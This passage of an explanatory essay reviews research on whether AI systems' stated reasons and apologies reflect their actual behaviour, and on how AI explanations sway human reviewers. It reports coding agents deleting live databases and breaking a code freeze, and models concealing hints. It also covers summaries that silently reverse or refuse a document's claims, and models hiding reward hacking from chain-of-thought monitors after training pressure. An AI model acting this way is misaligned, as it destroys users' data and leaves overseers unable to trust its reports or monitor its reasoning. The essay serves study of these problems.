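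The models wiped live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database. They wiped none in the 15 sessions without it, but the researchers had designed that version so that even a reckless agent couldn't do the harm. The first result is more informative because it shows that the models often destroyed data during an ordinary task, with no attacker misleading them.

Wang and colleagues also tried several remedies in their replications. Restating a rule left most of the harm in place. Warning the agent of the specific danger and its consequence, for instance that the tests would erase the production database, reduced harm for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that the agents often failed to notice the hazard, and that ignoring a rule was a smaller part of the problem. If the original Replit agent was like them, its most faithful account would have been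 the excuse that it hadn't registered which database it was touching. Its confession would then have made it sound guiltier than it was. Confirming this would require Replit's own logs, since a replication can only show what similar agents tend to do.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an instruction isn't a real boundary if the agent can still carry out the forbidden action. It advises companies to keep records of prompts, credentials, approvals and commands so that an insurer can reconstruct a loss. With those records, a company would have much less need to ask the agent what happened.

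### Apologies and what follows them

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites earlier work in which robots that took responsibility for an error kept people's trust better than robots that blamed something else. That trust is deserved only if the apology indicates what the machine will do next. Lemkin had reason to doubt that it did, because two days after he announced the deletion, he tried to impose another code freeze and the agent broke it within seconds.

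In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested the link between apologies and later behaviour in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They told two copies of a model how the last round had gone, for example that one had cooperated and the other had defected, gaining at its partner's expense. Each copy decided whether to apologise and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and politeness. Each then saw the other's message and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

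How well an apology predicted cooperation depended heavily on the model. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated next time in about 73% of cases if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. After both sides had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often if it apologised (49% of cases) than if it didn't (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting and nearly always cooperated afterwards.

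Stated reasons were no more dependable. When a model had defected and then apologised or refused to, giving repairing trust as its reason, both copies of Claude went on to cooperate about 74% of the time. Both copies of Mistral cooperated in only about 23% of such cases, and both defected in about half. In one condition, Mistral apologised every time it had cooperated and its partner had defected, and both sides then defected in all 30 of those games.

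The models chose whether to apologise, so the study can't show that apologising changed what they did. They were also reacting to a defection the researchers had invented, in a game with nothing real at stake. But the study does show that the same words can predict opposite behaviour in different models. To judge an agent's apology, a user would have to look at how that agent behaved after earlier ones. For a coding agent even that may not be enough, because the next session often starts with no record of the apology unless someone has written the lesson into the agent's instructions.

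## A model that follows a hint and gives another reason

When a coding agent deletes a database, nobody can be sure what led it to do so, which makes its explanation hard to check. Researchers can avoid this problem by introducing an influence themselves. They give a language model a hint, confirm that the hint changed its answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasons. Models often leave it out, though how often depends on the model, the hint, and whether the researchers read the reasoning trace or only the final answer.

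### Planting a reason

The researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask the question again with a cue that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its stated reasons mention the cue. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose stated reasons mention it.

Suppose researchers ask a model whether Earth, Jupiter, Saturn or Neptune has the shortest day. The model correctly picks Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours. The researchers ask again and add, "An astronomy professor told me it's Saturn." This time the model picks Saturn, explaining that Saturn is the most flattened planet and that flattening is a sign of very fast rotation. Both claims are true, so the reason is plausible. But the model would have picked Jupiter without the professor's hint.

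Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and that even a missing comma can change its answer. Some answers would therefore have switched without the hint, and ignoring this makes the model look worse than it is. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and mentions the hint in 12 of them, a disclosure rate of 40%. If 5 of the other 18 would have switched anyway, the hint caused only 25 switches, and the true rate is 12 out of 25, or 48%.

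The test also identifies only one cause. The model may have deferred to the professor and made up the point about flattening afterwards, or the professor's remark may have drawn its attention to Saturn, where it found an argument that decided its answer. The wording of the reason doesn't show which happened. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, which discusses models that explain human decisions, Wang (2026) suggests asking whether a narrator who knew only the choice could have written the same rationale. In this case, a narrator who knew only that the model chose Saturn could have written the sentence about its shape.

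### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their cues included a suggested answer and worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The cues shifted the models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the experiment tested a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. The results don't fit that picture, although a cue might also have shaped the reasoning without appearing in it.

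Companies have since trained reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. However, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other language models do.

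Young extended the Anthropic test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a person's suggestion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and information that someone had obtained improperly. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Among those cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

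Deciding whether a trace acknowledges a hint takes some judgment. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was a person's suggestion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The choice of method could explain a gap between 50% and 60%, but not the gap between 40% and 90%.

Young found that models were least likely to mention hints from their own supposed earlier answers (35.5%) and other people's suggestions (53.9%). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints involving hidden metadata or the grading system. Those hints are more disreputable, so models should mention them least if they are leaving out hints to protect their image. Young also describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints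 and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A person might behave similarly, remarking on a hint that seems wrong and following a useful one without comment.

### Traces and final answers

Most users never see a full reasoning trace. The daughter in the health assistant case read only the assistant's reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares reasoning traces with replies in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a reasoning model's answer.

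| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The model mentioned the hint in its final answer in about a third of cases and in its trace in almost nine out of ten. The trace count relies on keywords, so it includes traces like "the professor thinks it's Saturn, but I'll work it out," in which the model mentions the hint but denies that it had any influence.

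*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a related experiment in which researchers inserted reasoning into a model's trace, confirmed that it changed the output, and asked the model to explain that output. When the inserted reasoning was blatantly bad, most models almost never mentioned it. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 17.9% of cases, but mentioned sensible-sounding insertions much more often. The models hadn't written the inserted text, so they may treat their own reasoning differently. But in this experiment they tended to leave out the worst reasons, which the experiments on traces had not found.

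The explanation the user sees is therefore probably more selective than the trace and more likely to give acceptable reasons. One would expect this if developers mostly reward models for the text that users see.

### Summaries that change their source

A model can also depart from its instructions without saying so. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents, where the only job is to report what the document claims. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, and each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in their claim. One made a claim the models accept, such as that a vaccine is safe, and the other made a conflicting one, such as that the vaccine is dangerous. A model could add a separate warning and still pass.

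All 22 model versions tested reported the conflicting claims less accurately, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, accurately summarizing about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. The gap tended to be wider in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, it was 7.2 points for the model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 26.1 points for the one with 70 billion.

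Some of these failures were refusals, which a user would notice. On safety-related topics, Claude Sonnet refused to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting documents and reversed the claim without warning in only 1.3%. One version of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, reversed the claim without warning in 46.9%, which would leave readers believing the opposite of what the document claimed.

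Asking the models to reason first often made matters worse, widening the gap for the larger Llama model to 40.7 points. When GPT-4o's reasoning failed, it typically discussed the document's structure or style without mentioning that the claim seemed false. Claude usually argued in its traces that the document was misinformation and then declined to report the claim. Zahraei and colleagues consider Claude's pattern especially dangerous because it looks responsible. However, they use "faithful" to mean true to the document. Claude's traces may well have been faithful to the reason it acted on, since they gave the claim's apparent falsity as the reason for not reporting it. GPT-4o's traces left that reason out, even though changing the claim was enough to change the summary.

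### How training selects acceptable reasons

Zahraei and colleagues also traced when the gap appeared. Developers typically train a model first on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better, which is called preference training. The large Tulu 3 model accurately summarised 90.9% of the conflicting documents on safety-related topics after the first stage, but only 36.3% after preference training. Most of the added failures were silent reversals, which a reader can't see. These rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while summaries that merely hedged the claim rose from 2.3% to 4.9%.

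The researchers suspect that the training pairs marked accurate summaries of objectionable claims as the worse answers. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because preference training still added 11.5 points to the gap in a separate run without safety data.

This can happen even if no developer wants false reasons, because raters mostly judge how a reason reads. Suppose a model is equally likely to explain its answer by citing the professor or Saturn's shape, and raters slightly prefer the explanation about Saturn's shape. If each round of training multiplies the odds of that explanation by 1.2, the model will give it 86% of the time after ten rounds, regardless of which reason actually led to the answer.

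Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. Reasoning traces are supposed to escape this pressure because developers generally try not to reward or punish what a model writes there. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues gave evidence for this practice in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They had one OpenAI model read another's traces to look for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. This could work far better than watching only the second model's actions and outputs. But when they trained models not to write about hacking, some of the hacking continued and the models hid their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi stresses how little pressure it takes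 to make models hide their intentions.

Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

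Anyone who monitored this model by counting hacking terms would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned 89 and omitted 11. If the number of shortcuts then rose in line with the signs of hacking, it took roughly 126 at the end, mentioning about 80 and omitting about 46. The number of shortcuts it mentioned fell by only a tenth, while hacking terms fell by 61%. So the model probably wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention, or stopped discussing ones that it considered but didn't take.

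The penalty was probably responsible. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Because this compares only two runs, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Even after the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so a reader would have caught most of them but underestimated the total.

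Google's accident suggests that training can unintentionally teach a model to conceal its reasons, and other companies have made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning traces to the system that assigned rewards, and also affected two other models. This exposure could have taught the models to write more acceptable traces, but it doesn't by itself show that they learned to do so.

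Leaving reasoning traces out of the scoring may not be enough to protect them. In the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models for admitting in their final output that they had cheated in a certain way. The models also stopped admitting it in their reasoning, which the researchers had not penalised. These were toy tasks, but developers routinely train on final outputs, so it matters whether the result holds for other tasks.

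### In defence of reasoning traces

Some researchers think hint experiments make reasoning traces look less useful than they are. Leaving out a cue isn't lying unless the model knows the cue influenced its answer, which is doubtful. Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed. He finds the results messy and thinks other factors explain much of the models' apparent success.

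This is a good defence against a charge of dishonesty, but a sincere omission misleads the reader just as much. The defence is less convincing when the trace mentions the hint and the final answer doesn't, because the model then had the information in its own text. Even that doesn't prove an intention to deceive, since models leave most of a trace out of the final answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the related argument that any explanation in words has to leave things out, because a model's computation runs along many paths at once. An explanation that looks unfaithful may only be incomplete. Developers who train models to pass hint tests may also get models that recite hints without reporting what else shaped the decision.

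Saturn's shape may have played some part in the model's answer, but an incomplete explanation can leave out what an overseer needs to know. The hospital's explanation was also incomplete, because it cited medical need and left out the red sports car. Researchers may also expect too much of reasoning traces. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using these traces treat them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

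The hint may affect the answer by influencing the reasoning the model writes. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that a model makes many small choices as it writes, and a hint can bias each one. The model in the example would then have reached Saturn through the argument about its shape, but looked for that argument because of the professor. The experiment with inserted reasoning supports part of this view, since it shows that a trace's content can change the output. If this view is right, a trace can be part of how the model decided and still give a biased picture of why.

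The strongest argument for traces concerns tasks that a model can't do without writing things down. In 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* proposed treating a trace as a scratchpad rather than a story about the model's reasoning. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything, because that takes no working out, but it may need to write down the steps of a long calculation or a complicated plan to carry them out. Emmons and colleagues found support for this by giving Google's Gemini models simple hints and hints that took some work to use. The models often followed the simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely managed this with the complex ones.

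This is reassuring about elaborate schemes, which would be hard to carry out without leaving something in the trace. It is less reassuring about the decisions people most often want explained, such as rejecting a job applicant, classifying a patient as non-critical or refusing a question because it contains the word "shot". An AI system may need no written reasoning to make these decisions, so its trace is weak evidence of why it made them.

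Hint tests may also overstate how often models hide their reasons in ordinary use. Researchers choose hints that are likely to work, and disclosure rates count only the cases where a hint changed the answer. Suppose hints change 29% of a model's answers, the average in Young's experiment. The model would then silently follow the hint in about 17% of all hinted answers at a disclosure rate of 40%, and in about 3% at a rate of 90%. But some of the hints resemble ordinary use, since people often tell chatbots what they think the answer is. Young also cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that unfaithful reasoning is frequent in more natural settings.

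Traces may not stay informative, even if they are now. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their traces as a safety advantage, because a model that can't easily shape its trace will struggle to hide anything in it. But Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control over its traces, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

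By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better initial training improves what models can do without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers expect this reasoning to become harder to monitor as models get smarter, though they call both of their measures imperfect proxies.

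## Reviewers who receive reasons with AI recommendations

People who approve or reject an AI system's decisions usually get a recommendation, perhaps with a paragraph of reasons. In a field experiment with real funding proposals, the reasons made reviewers more likely to follow the recommendation but didn't improve their decisions. The reasons ought to have helped, since a bad argument is easier to spot than a bad recommendation.

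MIT Solve runs yearly competitions that offer up to $1 million in funding for projects that tackle social problems. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 proposals for the 2024 competition on health equity, deciding whether each was good enough for the next round. Some criteria were factual and others called for judgment. Of the reviewers, 72 counted as experts because they worked for Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it.

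OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Reviewers saw no recommendation, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons. Each reviewer worked under two of these conditions, picked at random. The researchers treat the reasons as plausible narratives and don't assume these match how GPT-4 reached its verdicts. The experiment therefore measures how plausible reasons affect reviewers, whether or not the reasons are faithful.

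### Three versions of one experiment

The team has reported this experiment at least three times, and its conclusions have become less favourable to reasons each time. In the 2024 version, reviewers with either kind of AI help failed proposals 9 percentage points more often than reviewers without it. On criteria that called for judgment, they followed GPT-4 12 points more often when it gave reasons. On factual criteria the reasons made no difference, and experts behaved much like everyone else. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* described the version with reasons as "particularly effective" because reviewers followed it more, but that is an improvement only if the advice is good.

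The next version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,002 decisions, about 13 per reviewer. Reviewers with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, especially when it advised rejection. They also made better decisions than reviewers working alone. Reviewers who received reasons complied more than those who received only a recommendation, but their decisions were no better.

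The latest version is more negative about reasons. Its abstract, for a November 2026 talk to TECHNIS, a research group that studies innovation, says that recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with reasons. Reviewers who saw reasons were especially likely to follow advice to reject, so they turned down many more proposals that an independent expert panel would have passed. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the paper's explanation that reasons suppress "productive overrides", cases where a reviewer rightly goes against the AI.

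Reviewers who saw reasons did better than unaided reviewers in the 2025 version but not in the 2026 one. The team may have changed how it judged quality or analysed the data. The result may also have been close to the threshold for statistical significance. If the benefit from bare recommendations fell just above that threshold and the benefit from reasoned ones just below it, the team would report that only the bare ones worked, although the two hardly differed. Both versions found that reasons didn't make decisions any better than bare recommendations did, and that finding is safer to rely on.

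The extra compliance that reasons produce also seems to be limited mainly to rejections and questions of judgment. The technology consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that people agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time whether or not it gave reasons, compared with 54% for people who never saw its advice. If those figures are right, the recommendation itself accounted for most of the increase in agreement.

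When reviewers accept more of an AI's rejections, they can do more harm even if their overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting 60 proposals and is wrong about 20 of them. Reviewers who see only the recommendations overrule 10 of the 20 wrong rejections and 10 of the 40 correct ones. They make 20 mistakes, losing 10 good proposals and letting through 10 weak ones. Reviewers who also see reasons overrule only 5 of each. They also make 20 mistakes, but they lose 15 good proposals and let through 5 weak ones. This does more harm because a weak proposal that gets through faces another round of review, while a good one that is rejected isn't considered again.

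According to Okoone, the researchers attribute the effect on rejections to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting a proposal also commits nobody to spending money. Mills's point about people dropping plans they couldn't defend may also apply, since a reviewer who rejects a proposal with GPT-4's paragraph in front of her has a defense ready. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask reviewers what they expected to have to defend.

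One result in the 2024 version seems to point the other way. Reviewers who clicked more on the AI's factual grounds for failing a proposal overruled it more often, particularly when it gave reasons. Reading the reasons closely may have made them sceptical, but the study did not assign reviewers to click more, and those who already doubted a verdict would be likely to look harder at it.

The evidence about bad rejections is also weaker than the total of 3,002 decisions suggests, because it depends on which of the 48 proposals GPT-4 wrongly rejected and what it wrote about them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might make fewer bad recommendations but would probably argue for them better.

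### Other people's reasons as one's own

Reviewers can follow an AI's reasons and also start giving them as their own. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding agent to study data and recommend a policy. At each of several steps, the analysts had two defensible options. A coin flip they didn't know about decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

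Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts chose the agent's option for 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

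The trial can't show whether the analysts' accounts were unfaithful. If the agent's argument convinced them, it was part of their actual reason, and they left out only where it came from. If they went along with the agent to save effort and adopted its argument afterward, their stated reason was false. The trial also had no group that learned the agent's preference without its argument, so the preference alone might have produced much of the effect. Deferring to the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible. But anyone who audited these analysts by reading their justifications would have seen little trace of the coin flip that settled most of their choices.

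Giving reasons doesn't always increase reliance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw explanations accepted no more of the AI's advice than people who saw none. Eye tracking showed that the explanations drew their attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging, which fits the idea that people read the reasons instead of checking the work.

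A stated reason can also make people more likely to reject an AI's recommendation. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overruled an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender rather than facts relevant to the task. These participants distrusted the recommendation, whereas the people who read about Taylor's rejection responded to a sexist reason by blaming the developer. But the participants' overrides were no more accurate than the others. Noticing an objectionable reason didn't show them whether the recommendation was wrong in the case before them.

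### Noticing a false reason

Plausible but unfaithful explanations would do less harm if reviewers could tell false reasons from true ones. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who wanted help with a headline, and showed them AI responses in 11 styles. Some styles gave no justification, some explained the headline before or after offering it, and two gave an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make false.

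People first rated their trust in each response separately, from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged close to 4 and didn't differ reliably between styles, so the false explanations did about as well as the rest. When people then ranked the responses side by side for trust, they placed the false explanations below the ordinary ones but above a response that gave no reason and only claimed careful thought.

Nobody showed participants how the model had chosen its headline, so even when they could compare explanations, they had no direct way to tell which were false. They may have just found the false ones less convincing. In their comments, people complained about irrelevant information and metaphors, which make an explanation less plausible. The headlines could also differ between responses, and a weak headline could make the explanation attached to it seem worse.

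The researchers also assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, which they name as a key limitation. The assumption is doubtful because some models follow hints without mentioning them. A model told to lie about its reasons may also be unable to identify its real ones, so some of the "false" explanations could have been right by accident. In effect, the study compares explanations a model wrote when told to deceive with those it wrote in the ordinary way.

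Deceptive explanations can persuade people more than accurate explanations or none at all, according to work by Danry and colleagues (2025) cited in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). This is plausible because someone inventing a reason can pick the most persuasive one available, without being limited to the truth. But an explanation can mislead people about the world without being unfaithful, and an unfaithful explanation can be true, like the remark about Saturn's shape.

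People can be persuaded even about things they know well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from two tests of common sense. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o argue for and against the correct answer (here, the bedroom) and one wrong answer. Its argument against the bedroom was that people in many households share one.

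People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Arguments against an answer lowered its rating, by more than a point on average when the answer was correct. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered the ratings of correct ones. The researchers suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for something obvious.

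Subtracting the average rating of the wrong answers from that of the correct ones shows how well people told them apart:

| What people read with the answer | Gap, social questions | Gap, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| Argument for it | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Argument against it | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, which could account for part of the difference. The change in raters less easily explains why arguments for and against a wrong answer had opposite effects. GPT-4o wrote all of these arguments on request, so people were responding to arguments that don't show why a model would choose an answer.

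### Right answers and wrong ones

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether reasons help people judge answers that are definitely right or wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school, and so could follow an argument about physics but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

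The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answers. The others also saw its reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments on both sides. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper's own figures don't fit that conclusion very well. It reports accuracy and the share of right answers that people accepted, from which one can work out the share of wrong answers they accepted. Half the answers were wrong, so accuracy (A) is the average of the share of right answers accepted (R) and the share of wrong answers rejected. In percentages, the share of wrong answers accepted is therefore

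W = R + 100 − 2A.

For people who saw only the answer, this gives 60.9 + 100 − 107.6 = 53.3%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

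People were more accurate with every kind of explanation than without one. Those who read the trace were as accurate as those who read both sides. Trace readers accepted about 15 points more right answers than the answer-only group and only 2 points more wrong ones, which suggests that the traces carried some information. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers more, by 5 points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

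The paper's measure of "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, yet according to the introduction, traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust. A footnote attributes the high figure to people's limited knowledge of the subject, but that knowledge was limited in every group.

None of these differences is reliable. Each condition had about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about 7 points, and it may be larger because each person made several judgments. The 5-point rise in wrong answers accepted and the 6-point fall with two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. The experiment is too small to show whether explanations mislead people or help them.

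Marusich and colleagues ran a larger study with 320 people. Participants used a short table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o to guess whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw the prediction without an explanation, and others saw it with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one. The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't reliably change their accuracy.

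The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it didn't. This may be partly because participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, while a hospital reviewer or a recruiter rarely finds out so soon. The researchers also found signs that more persuasive explanations made people slower and worse at telling good predictions from bad, but they call that analysis exploratory.

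Greater reliance on GPT-4o would be expected to change accuracy only slightly, because the model was right about 70% of the time. Suppose explanations make people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy rises by 5 points on the 70% of cases where it is right and falls by 5 points on the other 30%, a net gain of 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss that. With a model that is right half the time, the gain would be zero, and with one that is usually wrong, the same explanations would lower accuracy. A study may therefore find no effect on accuracy simply because its AI system was mediocre.

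### Accepting, trusting and blaming

None of these experiments measured blame, and a reason that gets a wrong answer past a reviewer won't necessarily calm an angry customer. The reviewer uses the reason to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, while the customer already knows it was wrong and uses the reason to judge whether the system could and should have done better.

A reason can make someone less likely to follow an AI's advice while also reducing blame if the advice turns out badly. Suppose the health assistant had recommended an amount of juice and said, "I have no access to his records." The daughter would be less likely to follow the advice, but she might also blame the assistant less if it turned out badly. If the assistant had said, "I checked his full records and the current guidelines," she would be more likely to follow the advice and would have more to complain about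 if it went wrong.

Trust is also different, because it is an expectation about how a system will generally behave. Someone with 200 applications to review may accept a recommendation she doesn't trust because checking it would take an hour. An excuse can also lower both blame and trust, as it did for the employee whose trains were late. In the headline study, people only said they trusted an assistant, and they had nothing at stake if they were wrong.

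Acceptance can be used as a measure of lower blame only if the reason works as a justification, persuading people that the decision was sound, and they still think so after learning of the harm. They must also regard the machine as something they can blame, which many readers of the stories about Taylor did not. Stated trust can be used as a measure of acceptance only if people act on what they say when they could lose something by being wrong.

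A single experiment could check most of this. Researchers could give people a recommendation with or without a reason, record whether they follow it, ask how much they trust the system, reveal that the recommendation was wrong, and then ask about blame. If the reasons that led the most people to follow the recommendation also lowered blame the most, studies of reviewers would be useful evidence about blame. For now, those studies are evidence only about whether oversight works.

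### What helps reviewers

Giving reviewers arguments on both sides is the most discussed remedy. In the exam experiment, people who read both sides accepted wrong answers at the lowest rate, and the Solve researchers have suggested testing something similar. But these people also accepted fewer right answers than people who read the trace, and that loss grows as AI systems improve. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100 and people respond as they did in the experiment. People who read both sides would catch 5.3 of the 10 errors, compared with 4.5 for people who read the trace, but they would reject about 29 of the 90 right answers instead of 22. These numbers are only a rough guide, because people would probably trust a better system more, but catching one more error seldom justifies rejecting eight or nine more right answers.

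Two-sided arguments may also help some people and confuse others. In the common-sense study, they narrowed the gap between correct and wrong answers, probably because people already knew which answers were correct, and arguments against those answers only made them doubt. Similarly, in the exam experiment, Palod and colleagues found that people who thought they couldn't solve a problem did best with both sides, while those familiar with it got more from the trace or its summary. A newly hired reviewer may therefore need the opposing argument more than an experienced one.

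Comparing explanations has a narrower use. People ranked false explanations lower once they saw them beside others, but comparison exposes the explanation that looks worst. If a false explanation is the best written of the set, it will only look better beside the others. Reviewers would probably learn more from comparing decisions. A reviewer who sees that the system approved a nearly identical proposal last week has reason to doubt its objection to this one, however well worded the objection is.

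Some researchers have replaced the explanation with a confidence figure. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people recovered from the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time after reading its explanation and 37.5% of the time after seeing only its estimated chance of being right. The differences among the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers first called the result a "persuasion paradox" in their title, but they later toned down the paper, and the revised abstract says that no single strategy works everywhere. The usefulness of a confidence figure also depends on how well the system can estimate its own accuracy.

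Paying people to be right makes them a little less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave people hard questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. People could decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did, and they were right about a third as often as people without it. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, people followed the advice less and admitted ignorance more, though still far less than people without the AI. Participants in the exam experiment also earned bonuses, but most groups still accepted over half of the wrong answers.

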